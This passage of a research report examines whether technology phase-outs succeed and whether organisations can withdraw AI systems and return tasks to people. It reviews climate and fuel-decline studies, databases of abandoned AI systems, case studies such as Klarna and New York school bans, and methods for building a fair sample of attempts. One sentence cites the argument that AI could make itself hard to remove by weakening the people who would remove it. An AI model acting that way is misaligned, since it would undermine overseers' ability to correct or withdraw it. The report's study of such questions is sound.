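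The study is a poor guide to phase-outs because its database does not report repeals, so the number of policies in a country can only rise. A similar count of health policies would miss New Zealand's repeal of its tobacco laws. The researchers say that governments have dismantled few climate policies, so the omission may do little harm to an estimate of total emissions, but it would make an estimate of how often phase-outs last unreliable.

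The other problem is that emissions per unit of output can fall while total emissions grow. If an economy doubles and its emissions rise by half, emissions per unit of output fall by 25 per cent. China had adopted more than 245 of the policies by 2022, second only to the United States, and its total emissions were still rising. The researchers got similar results when they modelled total emissions, so the policies may well have slowed the rise, but that is different from removing a technology.

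### Declines without a list of attempts

Vinichenko and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from falls in fuel use. They studied the coal, oil and gas used to generate electricity between 1960 and 2018 in 105 countries, which account for more than 97 per cent of the world's electricity. They left out countries that used less than 10 terawatt-hours a year, about what Uruguay uses, because closing a single plant there could look like a national transformation. They also totalled the figures for five world regions and for the whole world.

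They found 245 ten-year periods in which the use of a fuel declined. Their headline figure is the 147 cases in which the decline was larger than 5 per cent, measured in this way:

decline = (electricity from the fuel at the start − electricity from it at the end) / average total electricity supply

The 5 per cent is therefore a share of the country's total electricity supply, and the fuel's own output may have fallen by a much larger percentage. If a fuel supplies 5 per cent of a country's electricity and its use halves while total supply stays the same, the decline is 2.5 per cent and the case does not qualify. A fuel's share can also fall sharply without any decline by this measure. If a country generates 80 terawatt-hours a year from coal while its total annual supply grows from 100 to 200 over a decade, coal's share drops from 80 to 40 per cent, but the measured decline is zero.

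Some of the 147 cases are pledges by members of the coal alliance rather than past declines. For these, the researchers calculated how fast coal use would fall if each country kept its promise. The regional figures also overlap with the national ones, since the fall in British coal use is part of the fall across the OECD.

This set cannot show how often governments fail, because every case in it is a decline or a promised decline. The coal case studies that Diluiso and colleagues collected have the same limitation. The right-hand column of this table lists the missing cases.

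| | Use fell by more than 5% | Use fell by less, or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Government tried to cut it | Included | Missing |
| Government did not try | Included | Missing |

To calculate a success rate for governments' decisions, a researcher would need both cells in the top row.

The data could also show how often declines occur. Five full decades of data on three fuels in 105 countries give 1,575 combinations, and at most about 9 per cent of them had a decline that qualified. The figure would be higher without the many countries that never burned enough of a fuel to reduce it by so much, but it would still mix deliberate decisions with accidents such as the industrial collapse after the end of the Soviet Union.

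The researchers also excluded 97 declines in which use returned to its original level within ten years. These were 28 per cent of all the declines they found if the 245 exclude them, and 40 per cent if the 245 include them. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how quickly countries can move away from a fuel, but it filters the sample by outcome, so using the 147 cases to judge whether declines last would repeat the error with the surviving mutual funds. The filter also works less well for recent cases, because a decline that ended in 2018, when the data stop, had no time to reverse.

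The study is much better evidence of what declines have been possible, and where. Eleven declines exceeded 30 per cent, ten of them in countries using less than 50 terawatt-hours a year, such as Denmark. Among larger countries, Britain's coal use fell fastest, by 30 per cent of electricity supply between 2007 and 2017. American coal use fell by 19 per cent between 2008 and 2018, but declines in other systems of that size rarely exceeded 10 per cent. Worldwide, the only notable decline was in oil, which fell by 5 per cent between 1977 and 1987 as coal largely replaced it.

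Vinichenko and colleagues sought these precedents to judge plans for limiting global warming to 1.5°C. About half of the plans they examined require coal use in Asia to fall faster than any fossil fuel did in the 43 cases from larger countries and regions. They point out that the lack of a precedent does not prove that a faster decline is impossible, since new technologies and policies may change what countries can do.

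### Policies with forecasts instead of results

The decline policies that Trencher and colleagues collected in 2025, by contrast, are deliberate decisions, but nobody has yet recorded how they turned out.

The 233 policies come from reports that ten industrialised countries sent to the United Nations in December 2022. These countries had the highest emissions since 1990, apart from Russia, Spain and Ukraine, which the researchers left out because their reports were unavailable in English or affected by war. The policies range from Germany's law ending coal power to Japan's purchase of electric refuse lorries. Some, such as South Australia's aim for half of new cars sold in 2030 to produce no emissions, only encourage a substitute.

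Trencher and colleagues compared the policies' effects using governments' own forecasts of how much each would reduce emissions. Governments had published forecasts for only 98 of the 233 policies, or 42 per cent. The researchers discarded three because they implied a cut of more than 100 per cent of the sector's annual emissions. Among the remaining 95, policies that scored highly for features such as legal force, speed and coverage had an average forecast reduction of 3.8 per cent of a sector's emissions, against 1.1 per cent for weaker ones. Once the researchers allowed for these features, it made no clear difference whether a policy targeted the old technology directly or promoted a replacement.

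This shows that governments expect more from stricter policies, which is unsurprising. An official forecasting the effect of a complete ban will probably begin by assuming that people obey it. The forecast then depends partly on how strict the policy is, so the two would be related even if every ban later failed. Trencher and colleagues call their findings tentative and warn that governments do not publish all the assumptions behind their figures.

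The reports are meant to describe current and planned measures, so they probably leave out most policies that governments had abandoned by 2022. The list therefore can't replace a search of old legislation.

### Comparing the denominators

The table sets out what each group of researchers started from and what they tested.

| Study | Starting list | Test | Result | What is missing for a success rate |
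|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poirier and Hoffman (treaty review) | 224 evaluations, of which 82 could be combined, covering 53 treaties | Measurable effect in the intended direction | Clear effects only in trade and finance | A verdict on each treaty; treaties nobody evaluated |
| Stechemesser and colleagues | About 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries | Sudden large drop in a sector's emissions | 63 successful interventions | Slow and small effects; results for single policies |
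| Vinichenko and colleagues | Fossil fuel use for electricity in 105 countries | Ten-year fall of more than 5% of total electricity supply | 147 declines and pledges | Attempts that produced no decline |
| Trencher and colleagues | 233 decline policies in ten countries | Governments' forecasts of emission cuts | Larger forecasts for stricter policies | Actual outcomes |
| Arvanitopoulos and colleagues | 3,917 climate policies in 43 countries | Link between number of policies and emissions per unit of output | 27.5 billion tonnes avoided | Results for single policies; repeals |

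Averaging these studies would not give a general success rate. Each of the first four contains a pair of numbers that looks like a rate, but the pairs measure different things, so their average of 36 per cent is meaningless, however plausible it sounds. The 20 of 53 treaties (38 per cent) are those that concerned trade and finance. The 63 of 1,500 policies (4 per cent) is a number of policy combinations divided by a number of single policies. The 147 of 245 declines (60 per cent) is roughly the share that were large, although the 147 also include pledges. The 98 of 233 decline policies (42 per cent) are those for which a government had published a forecast.

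Giving the larger studies more weight would not help, because the studies estimate different quantities. Weighting makes an average more precise when every study estimates the same quantity with a different amount of chance error. Here, a weighted average would mostly reflect whichever database had the most entries.

The samples also overlap. Stechemesser and colleagues record Britain's move away from coal power as two sudden drops, and Vinichenko and colleagues record it as one of the fastest declines. The move also lowered the British emissions that Arvanitopoulos and colleagues analysed, so averaging the three studies would count it three times.

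Hoffman's team could reasonably combine 82 studies because each had estimated a treaty's effect. Even so, they were averaging across treaties on trade, health and torture, and the results differed so much that they reported policy areas separately.

### Whether any study gives a base rate

A base rate for phase-outs is the share of all attempts in a defined group that succeeded. None of the five studies provides one for technologies that people already depend on. Vinichenko and colleagues recorded outcomes but had no list of attempts. Trencher and colleagues included attempts among the many policies they recorded, but not whether those attempts succeeded. The two databases of climate policies contain some phase-outs, but the researchers judged them by their effect on national emissions. Most of the treaties Hoffman studied dealt with subjects other than phase-outs.

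Vinichenko and colleagues come closest to measuring dependence. In a country with steady electricity demand, a fuel can fall by more than 5 per cent of total supply only if it supplied more than that at the start, so most of their cases involve a fuel that mattered. In nearly all the larger cases outside the former Soviet Union, another source replaced much of the lost electricity. Like the end of CFCs, these declines are therefore only weak evidence that a society would give up a service altogether.

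The list compiled by Trencher and colleagues could eventually be used to calculate a base rate, because they compiled it before anyone could know how most of the policies would end. Researchers could pick out the binding decisions to end a technology or halve its use, and check each one at its deadline. Many of those deadlines are in the 2030s or later, so most of the cases are still open. For now, the available rates each cover one technology and come from small groups of cases, such as the 10 national decisions to end nuclear power, of which 4 have been completed.

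## AI systems that were withdrawn

The closest evidence on whether delegation to AI can be undone comes from AI systems that organisations have given up. Three groups of researchers have collected cases showing that organisations do withdraw AI systems, including some that made important decisions about people. None of the groups counted how many systems organisations had kept.

An organization can also withdraw an AI system without reversing the delegation of a task to software. If a company scraps its hiring software and buys a better program, it still uses software to choose whom to interview. It reverses the delegation only if its recruiters take the task back.

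### Earlier collections

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) documents 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand in which governments paused or cancelled automated decision systems. It uses the term for any technical system designed to help or replace human decision-making. During 2020, the researchers asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites.

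| When the government stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| During investigation or development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After putting the system into use | 31 |
| Before any known use, through a ban or moratorium | 18 |

Only the withdrawals of the 31 systems already in use could count as phase-outs. The other 30 cases are closer to restraint, although the distinction is not always clear. Many of the 18 early bans concerned facial recognition, and Redden and colleagues suspect that some of the affected police forces had already tried it through outside companies.

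Some of the 31 systems made serious decisions about large numbers of people. Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015. Australia's "robodebt" system ran for nearly four years and wrongly told thousands of people that they had been overpaid benefits. Seventeen of the 31 cancellations involved critical media coverage, and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge.

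That pattern may partly reflect how the researchers searched. Court cases produce judgments and news reports, but when a council quietly stops paying for a system, the only record may be an unrenewed contract. Redden and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete, and say they partly wanted to learn what the public could easily find out. They also note that most governments publish no register of the systems they use. Without one, nobody can say what share of all the systems in use the 31 were.

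In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, deliberately including campaigns that failed. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. The other 16 were still in use, including Takaful, which Jordan's government uses to decide who receives cash assistance.

The researchers chose the 40 cases from a longer list, partly to cover different fields and partly because these cases had enough public documentation to reconstruct what happened. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new themes. This is a normal way to study how campaigns unfold, but it means the 60 per cent depends on chance and the researchers' choices, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often campaigns succeed.

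They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one organisation had dropped it. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, qualified because some American police departments gave it up, although dozens of cities still had contracts with the company. If 50 departments use a program and 10 drop it, this method counts the program as abandoned even though 40 departments still use it.

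Under the rule adopted for tobacco, the 40 cases are also campaigns rather than attempts. An attempt begins only when an owner decides to withdraw its algorithm, which never happened in Jordan, for example. The 16 algorithms that survived are therefore evidence that critics often fail to persuade owners, not that owners who decide to stop are unable to do so.

### From 2,109 incidents to 91 abandoned systems

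The largest and most recent of the three collections comes from *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which studies why organisations abandon AI systems, including ones they never finish. Chappidi and Singh began with the AIAAIC Repository, a public database to which people contribute reports of harm and controversy involving AI and algorithms. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025.

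They narrowed these down in two steps. First, they searched the field describing the system owner's response for words such as "suspension", "withdrawal" and "scrapped", which left 143 entries. The lead researcher then read each entry and the outside coverage it linked to, and removed another 52 because they did not involve an AI system or the owner had not really abandoned the system. The remaining 91 cases date from 2016 to 2025.

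Owners abandoned 77 of the 91 systems (85 per cent) after deployment. This is good evidence that organisations can withdraw AI they already use. It does not show that they usually abandon systems only after deployment, because unreleased systems rarely cause incidents.

To find less publicised cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who design, build or oversee AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 projects their organisations had abandoned and 5 that had continued but that respondents thought should have stopped. They also described 23 projects they considered justified.

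The two sources differ widely on why organisations stop. The table includes only two of Chappidi and Singh's six kinds of reason, because their text and summary table give different counts for the other four.

| | Incident database | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned systems | 91 | 12 |
| Abandoned after deployment | 77 (85%) | 1 (8%) |
| Ethical concerns contributed | 81 (89%) | 3 (25%) |
| Resource constraints contributed | 4 (4%) | 6 (50%) |

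Resource constraints include cost, time and a lack of expertise or computing power. Someone who had only the database would conclude that organisations withdraw AI because it discriminates or invades people's privacy, while someone who had only the survey would think that they more often run out of money or time. Both could be right about their own cases, because an incident database includes public controversies but not shelved office projects.

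The survey is too small to show which reason is more common overall. Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, so the respondents came from particular professional circles. The researchers also found it easier to get reports of continued projects than of abandoned ones.

The five projects that continued are valuable because almost no other source records them. In one, a respondent had warned that a tool for extracting lease details might invent information, but the client preferred to try an AI solution first. One person thought each of the five should stop, but nobody with the power to stop it had decided to, so 12 abandoned projects out of 17 do not amount to a withdrawal rate of 71 per cent.

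Some of the 12 may not have returned any work to people either. In three cases, the organisation stopped partly because buying an existing tool or hiring an outside developer was cheaper or easier. One of these organisations had been trying to build its own large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. If it bought access to another company's model instead, a researcher counting systems would record an abandonment even though the organisation depended on AI as much as before, or more.

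### Why 91 out of 2,109 is not a reversal rate

Dividing 91 by 2,109 gives 4.3 per cent. Chappidi and Singh use this figure only to show that the database rarely documents abandonment. For several reasons, it is not a valid estimate of the share of AI systems that organisations withdraw.

The 2,109 entries are incidents and controversies that somebody noticed and reported, so the database leaves out AI systems that work well or fail without anyone noticing. The entries are also not a list of attempted withdrawals, since in many cases the owner may never have considered withdrawing the system.

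The number of withdrawals is uncertain too. The keyword search could find a withdrawal only if a contributor had recorded it in the right field. If a company apologised in 2021 and quietly retired the system in 2023, the entry might still mention only the apology. And 14 of the 91 systems were abandoned before full deployment, so at most 77 were withdrawn from general use.

These errors do not all bias the estimate in the same direction, so the true rate could be far above or below 4.3 per cent. Suppose organisations use 100,000 AI systems, 2,000 of them cause a public incident, and owners withdraw 90 of those. The rate among incidents is 4.5 per cent. The overall rate also depends on how many of the other 98,000 systems owners quietly drop because they are expensive or not very useful, which the database would not show. If they drop 20,000, the overall rate is about 20 per cent, and if they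 drop only 100, it is about 0.2 per cent.

The exclusions create a different problem. Chappidi and Singh left out systems whose owners had later reinstated them, kept them running elsewhere or merely changed them. They give three examples:

- Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to operate them in Pittsburgh.
- Malta stopped its "Safe City" video surveillance programme, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later.
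- HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants, but kept the software.

Because of these exclusions, the 91 withdrawals cannot show how often a withdrawal lasts, just as the list by Vinichenko and colleagues could not show how often a decline in fossil fuel use lasts. Chappidi and Singh do not say how many of the 52 excluded entries were reinstatements. If 30 were, for example, owners made 121 withdrawals, and 91 of them (75 per cent) had lasted until the researchers looked. Chappidi and Singh call the "resurrection" of abandoned systems a likely outcome, and several survey respondents said that their organisations might revive a project if they had more time or staff.

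*The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes the AI Resist List, a newer database with a more openly persuasive purpose. Molnar helped build it to challenge the claim that AI's spread is inevitable. Its entries include lawsuits, strikes, campaigns against data centres and art projects, and many do not seek a withdrawal. In Japan, for example, a union asked a labour commission to make IBM disclose the data its AI used to help set wages, and won a favourable settlement. The list can refute the idea that nobody resists AI, but it records acts of resistance rather than their results. Molnar acknowledges that resistance does not always succeed.

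### Two bans in New York City's schools

Individual cases can show what a count of withdrawals leaves out. In January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, New York City's education department blocked it on school devices and networks. The department lifted this first ban in May, after about four months, and a researcher who stopped collecting data that summer would have recorded it as a failure.

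The city then reversed its policy again. Its March 2026 guidance did not limit AI by school grade, but on 2 September, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor announced a ban on generative AI for pupils through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that the ban was a one-year "pause" affecting about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's pupils. High school students could still use AI in limited ways, such as to learn about the technology itself. Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that Los Angeles also restricted students' use.

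Parents had pressed for the change, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), the announcement came so late that important details, including which tools it covered, were still unclear days before term began.

The two bans should count as separate cases. The first is close to restraint, because ChatGPT was so new that few lessons can have depended on it. The second came after pupils and teachers had had more than three years to get used to such tools, so it is a better test of whether an institution can withdraw them. Its outcome is not yet known. The pause is meant to last a year, so it could achieve its stated aim and still end with the tools returning to classrooms in September 2027. A dataset should therefore record both how long a ban was meant to last and whether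 it lasted that long.

The new rules for teachers are closer to delegation in the sense used here. Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that teachers may not use AI to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel students in crisis or develop special education plans. They may still use approved tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. Because the city has reserved only some decisions for people and still delegates other work, "New York schools banned AI" is too crude an entry for a list of reversals. It would be more accurate to record each task separately and check whether teachers had used AI for it before the rules.

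The city's ban does not cover assistive technology for pupils with disabilities or for those learning English. Losing the tools would plausibly be hardest for these pupils, in which case the city withdrew AI mainly where people depended on it least. A ban in school also does little to stop pupils from having a chatbot write their essays at home.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers delay or spread their payments, is probably the best-known example of a business that replaced people with AI and then reconsidered. It adopted the business version of ChatGPT in 2023, when it had about 5,000 employees. When employees left, Klarna often gave their work to AI instead of hiring replacements. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to fewer than 3,000 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Computer Weekly.

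Klarna kept its customer service AI running when it began hiring people again. News reports described the hiring in May 2025, and Chappidi and Singh cite Klarna as a company that backtracked on an "AI-first" policy. A reader who saw only the news reports might list it as a reversal. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said on an earnings call that the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year. CXM (2025), which covers customer service, reported that the system had saved the company about $60 million.

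So the AI was doing 22 per cent more work several months after the supposed reversal than before it. Its share of the work could still have fallen if customers' questions had increased by more than 22 per cent. This is possible, because Klarna's business was growing quickly, but it would be a change in the balance between people and AI rather than a phase-out.

A year later, the reports are still mixed. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) named Klarna and Ford among companies rehiring staff after AI failed to deliver what they expected. Sixteen days later, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant that uses AI to find products and buy them for customers. This shows that Klarna is still expanding its use of AI in other parts of the business, but it is not evidence about who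 answers complaints, because the assistant is separate from the customer service system.

Klarna's experience is evidence that a company can add people back to a service after relying heavily on AI, but not that it can then do without the AI, because Klarna has not tried. Headlines about rehiring are likely to overstate how far a company has reversed its use of AI, since hiring even a few people is news when the company has boasted of replacing them.

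### What remains after a system is switched off

Even if an organisation switches its system off completely, the earlier practice may not return. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for the effects of an AI system that persist after an organisation stops using it, and distinguishes six kinds. The table applies them to the company from the start of this report, which used software for five years to choose whom to interview and then dropped it.

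| Kind of debris | What persists | How it might appear in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Lost skill and judgement | Recruiters are out of practice at assessing applications |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Staff still sort applicants into the software's categories |
| Data | Records the system produced | Old scores remain in applicants' files |
| Accountability | Nobody responsible for repairs | No manager will review past rejections |
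| Equity | Harm to particular people | Applicants wrongly rejected have lost income |
| Legitimacy | General distrust | Good candidates avoid the company |

Capability, procedural and data debris most directly affect whether people can take a task back. The company's recruiters might still reproduce the software's choices when they read every application themselves, because they learned the job from its scores. The other three kinds mainly concern whether the organisation repairs the damage. A company could restore its old hiring methods and still owe something to the applicants it had wronged.

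Frimpong gives several reasons why the old practice does not return by itself. Staff may remember the system's thresholds as good practice, and targets may assume its speed. Its classifications may stay in the files and influence later decisions. People who have stopped exercising their own judgement may also have lost some of it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in a 1983 paper on industrial automation.

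These mechanisms are plausible, but Frimpong's two cases support them unevenly. The first is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It rated applicants from one to five stars. Because it learned from past hiring, which had favoured men, it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project, although a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Nobody outside the company has established whether the tool changed how recruiters judged applicants afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any such effect is an inference.

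The second case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Authorities removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances amid the financial and administrative fallout. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year it had still compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims. The case shows that harm can outlast a system, but it provides little evidence about whether officials could again assess claims competently without the algorithm, which is the harder question for reversing delegation.

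Among the cases that Johnson and colleagues collected, some algorithms were easier to replace with human judgement than others. When British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned, they could replace them across the country with teachers' own assessments, which were already available. American officials had a harder time after courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for public benefits, because they had to create a new process and train human assessors in a hurry. In Arkansas, one such algorithm had cut the hours of home care that disabled people received. A beneficiary asked the state simply to return to human assessment, but it took three years to get the algorithm withdrawn.

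The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, dismissed its helpline staff shortly before critics revealed that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms on which other processes depended. The charity could take Tessa offline quickly, but it could not easily restore the human service that the chatbot was meant to replace.

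In most cases where an algorithm had been in use, Johnson and colleagues also found no sign that the owner had reconsidered its past decisions. Companies did not reread rejected CVs, and a child welfare agency did not reopen closed investigations. An exception was a settlement in Idaho that guaranteed people their original home care budgets. The claimants' lawyers spent about 2,000 hours reaching it.

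The product may also survive. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica and began to advertise "data-driven community policing". SoundThinking acquired some of Geolitica's technology in 2023 and still maintains versions of the program. Other cities could therefore continue to buy PredPol's successor.

Frimpong proposes testing for lost capability by asking whether staff could perform the task competently today without the system. None of the three collections of withdrawn systems records the answer. An organisation could find out by testing its staff, comparing error rates and checking whether its written procedures still depend on the system. Frimpong's proposed protocol for shutting down AI systems includes such checks and a named officer responsible for any remaining problems. He doubts that many organisations would adopt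 it voluntarily, because an honest record of the damage could be used against them in court. He thinks regulators or large customers would have to require it, and organisations that report their own failures in good faith would need some legal protection.

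## Building a fair sample and applying it to AI

The collections of withdrawn AI systems and the lists of abandoned technologies both began with cases that somebody had noticed. To calculate a success rate, a researcher has to begin with decisions and only then find out how they ended. Suppose a researcher asks what share of the national governments that decided to end the use of an established product had done so 15 years later.

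That question specifies who decides, what they decide and when to check. "Can societies reverse a technology?" is too loose a question for counting cases, because a single success is enough to answer yes. The 15-year limit also excludes any decision made after 2011, because 15 years have not yet passed.

### Choosing the list

The sampling frame should come from a record officials made at the time of each decision. The best general source is probably the laws parliaments passed each year. Many countries also publish a code of the laws now in force, which is easier to search. But a code leaves out laws that have been repealed, just as a list of today's mutual funds leaves out funds that have closed.

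| Possible register | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Laws as passed, year by year | Decisions made without a law, such as Spain's nuclear phase-out; many local bans |
| Treaty registers | National decisions; whether members complied |
| The International Energy Agency's policy database | Repeals; products unrelated to energy or climate |
| Countries' climate reports to the United Nations | Policies that governments abandoned before reporting |
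| The AIAAIC Repository of AI incidents | Systems that caused no controversy; quiet withdrawals |
| Public contracts for software | Free tools; systems that staff built themselves; private companies |

Contracts may be the most promising source of AI cases, because they have start and end dates whether or not anyone complained about the system. The researcher would still have to find out whether somebody ordered the withdrawal and who does the work now, since a contract can end without any attempt to reverse the technology.

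Some long lists are unsuitable as samples, even if carefully compiled. Maas had gathered about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, many of which still needed analysis. The list is a rich source for studying why people hold back, but it cannot provide a success rate because it includes only cases that looked like restraint.

### Drawing the cases

Suppose the researcher searches the laws that 12 countries passed between 1950 and 2010 and finds 400 attempts. Tracing all 400 could take years, so the researcher has to choose some.

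Fearon and Laitin (2013), in *Integrating Qualitative and Quantitative Methods*, recommend choosing cases at random. They were writing about case studies of civil war, but researchers on other subjects face the same temptations. Researchers pick cases that illustrate their theory well, or that are easy to study because the researchers read the language or the country is rich enough to have good records. Some claim to have picked a "hard case" that their theory seems unlikely to explain. Fearon and Laitin knew of no published work in which the author announced a hard case and then found that the theory failed.

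Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case selection techniques in case study research* that small random samples can be unrepresentative. If a fifth of all attempts succeed, a random sample of five will contain no successes about a third of the time. The usual remedy is to divide the cases into groups, or strata, and draw at random within each.

Those groups must not depend on the outcome. Fearon and Laitin drew 25 countries after grouping them by region and by whether they had had a civil war. This suited their purpose of testing whether their explanation of civil war held up in individual countries. A sample drawn this way can't be used to estimate a success rate without further correction, because a researcher who draws 20 successes and 20 failures has fixed the rate at 50 per cent.

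For this question, it is better to group the attempts by how much people relied on the product when the government acted. Suppose most households or firms relied on the product in 80 of the 400 attempts. A simple random sample of 40 would include only about eight of these, so the researcher draws 40 from these 80 and 40 from the other 320.

| | Attempts in the frame | Drawn | Succeeded | Success rate |
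|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most households or firms relied on the product | 80 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Fewer people relied on it | 320 | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The two samples together contain 34 successes out of 80 attempts, or 43 per cent. This is too low for attempts in general, because products that most people relied on make up half the sample but only a fifth of the sampling frame. Weighting each group by its share of the frame gives 53 per cent. For AI that a whole society depends on, the 25 per cent success rate for products that most people relied on is more useful than either figure.

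A sample also carries less information when its cases are related. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster of related cases and *r*, from 0 to 1, measures how alike their outcomes are. If the 40 cases came in ten waves of four, like the waves of cigarette bans and nuclear exits, and *r* were 0.5, they would carry as much information as 16 unrelated cases.

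### Coding them

The researcher should publish the coding rules before anyone looks up an outcome. The rules already used for tobacco, coal, plastic bags and nuclear power would work. They define what counts as the start of an attempt, when an attempt has succeeded, how to tell open cases from unknown ones, and how to date an outcome that may later be reversed.

Dividing the work helps keep knowledge of the outcomes from influencing which cases are included. One person can prepare a file on each law, covering events only up to the day it passed, and a colleague who sees only that file can decide whether the law was an attempt to reverse a technology. Two other people then code the outcomes separately.

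The researcher should report how often the two coders agree and compare this with chance. Suppose they agree on 34 of the 40 cases, or 85 per cent. If each had labelled a quarter of the cases as successes at random, they would have agreed on 62.5 per cent on average. Their agreement is therefore 22.5 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 37.5, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.6. A score that low suggests that at least one rule is ambiguous. The coders should settle their disagreements by discussion but publish their original verdicts too.

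Finally, the researcher publishes the whole sampling frame, the cases drawn from it and the cases whose outcomes are unknown. If six of the 30 apparent failures actually had no outcome data, the success rate for the products most people relied on would be between 25 and 40 per cent, and the report should give that range.

### From the sample to AI

Suppose that all 40 outcomes are known and 10 are successes. Someone who wants to apply this to AI needs an argument like the following:

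1. About a quarter of past attempts to end the use of products that most people relied on succeeded.
2. An attempt to take tasks back from AI would resemble those attempts in whatever made them succeed or fail.
3. AI has no other feature that would greatly change the odds.
4. Therefore an attempt to take tasks back from AI would have about a one in four chance of success.

The sampling procedure supports only premise 1. Drawing 400 cases instead of 40 would make that premise more precise but would not strengthen premises 2 and 3. The conclusion also applies only if somebody attempts a reversal.

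*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) discusses the same step in judging whether climate plans are achievable. It uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between taking an inside view, which means studying the particular obstacles and plans of the case at hand, and taking an outside view, which means ignoring most of those details and looking at how similar cases turned out. The argument that AI could make itself hard to remove, by weakening the people who would remove it, is an inside view, while a base rate is an outside view.

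Jewell and Cherp reply to two criticisms of historical evidence. The first is that history may not show why things happened. They answer that reasoning by analogy is as valid as reasoning from mechanisms. The second is that the future will differ from the past. They agree but point out that the forces people expect to change the future often operated in the past too. For example, optimists about clean energy cite strong policies and falling costs, both of which shaped earlier energy transitions.

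Their second answer helps sort claims about AI. Competition between firms will make AI hard to give up, but it also made cheap coal hard to give up, so the historical success rate already includes at least part of the effect of competition. But no product in the sample replaced the workers, officials and soldiers on whom governments depend, as some claim AI could. Anyone who accepts that claim should reject premise 3, however good the sample is.

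The argument also needs a precise target. Jewell and Cherp begin by defining what somebody would have to do, on what scale and by when. Proposals about AI can differ greatly in what they require. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the ability to restrain AI development as something governments could lose, and considers an agreement that limits the computing power used to train new models. Under that agreement, people could keep using existing AI systems, and a company could comply fully without returning any tasks from AI to its staff. It is therefore hard to predict from phase-outs whether such an agreement would work, or from cases of restraint whether the company could return those tasks.

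### The dispute over the reference class

Premise 2 depends on the reference class, the group of past cases similar enough to AI to inform a forecast. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event can belong to many classes, and its probability may change with the class. A government that wants its benefits office to stop using AI is trying to end the use of a computer system, a labour-saving machine and a commercial product, and past attempts to end each of these could have a different success rate.

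*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. If thousands of organisations tried to withdraw AI systems, researchers could test which features predicted success. They could not test in the same way whether a whole society could withdraw them, because there is only one world economy to study.

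Suleyman compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which lead to other inventions and spread across the economy. He writes that for these technologies "proliferation is the default". The comparison is natural because AI also has uses in almost every industry, but it is partly circular as evidence about whether societies can stop a technology from spreading. A technology has to spread widely to count as general-purpose, so any technology that a society stopped early is excluded.

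That objection does not apply to phase-outs. They start after a technology has spread, so a class of widespread technologies contains the right kind of case. The researcher would need to know how many times governments tried to remove such a technology and how often they succeeded. Suleyman's examples do not provide those counts, since they are of rulers who kept technologies out.

Harrison has a different objection. He thinks general-purpose technologies may be the right comparison for what AI does, but not for whether anyone can restrain it. He argues that individual tinkerers developed many of the earlier technologies, whereas a few rich companies are building the most advanced AI while the United States and China compete.

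He proposes matching cases on two sets of features. The first, which he calls drivers, covers who is developing the technology, its scientific, strategic and commercial value, its makers' lobbying power, and what the public would lose without it. The second covers why people want restraint: whether the harm they fear is present or future, whether it could be catastrophic, and whether some event has already demonstrated it.

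These criteria are better than choosing whichever technology looks most like AI, because they concern forces that plausibly affect the outcome. His contrast with tinkerers is less convincing for a phase-out, because large companies and governments built the electricity grids, regardless of who made the first discoveries. Anyone trying to remove electricity would have to deal with the grids' owners and customers.

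Harrison also used his criteria mainly to find cases where protesters had some success. To apply them fairly, a researcher would score all 400 attempts in the frame against them before looking up the outcomes, then compare the success rates of close and distant matches.

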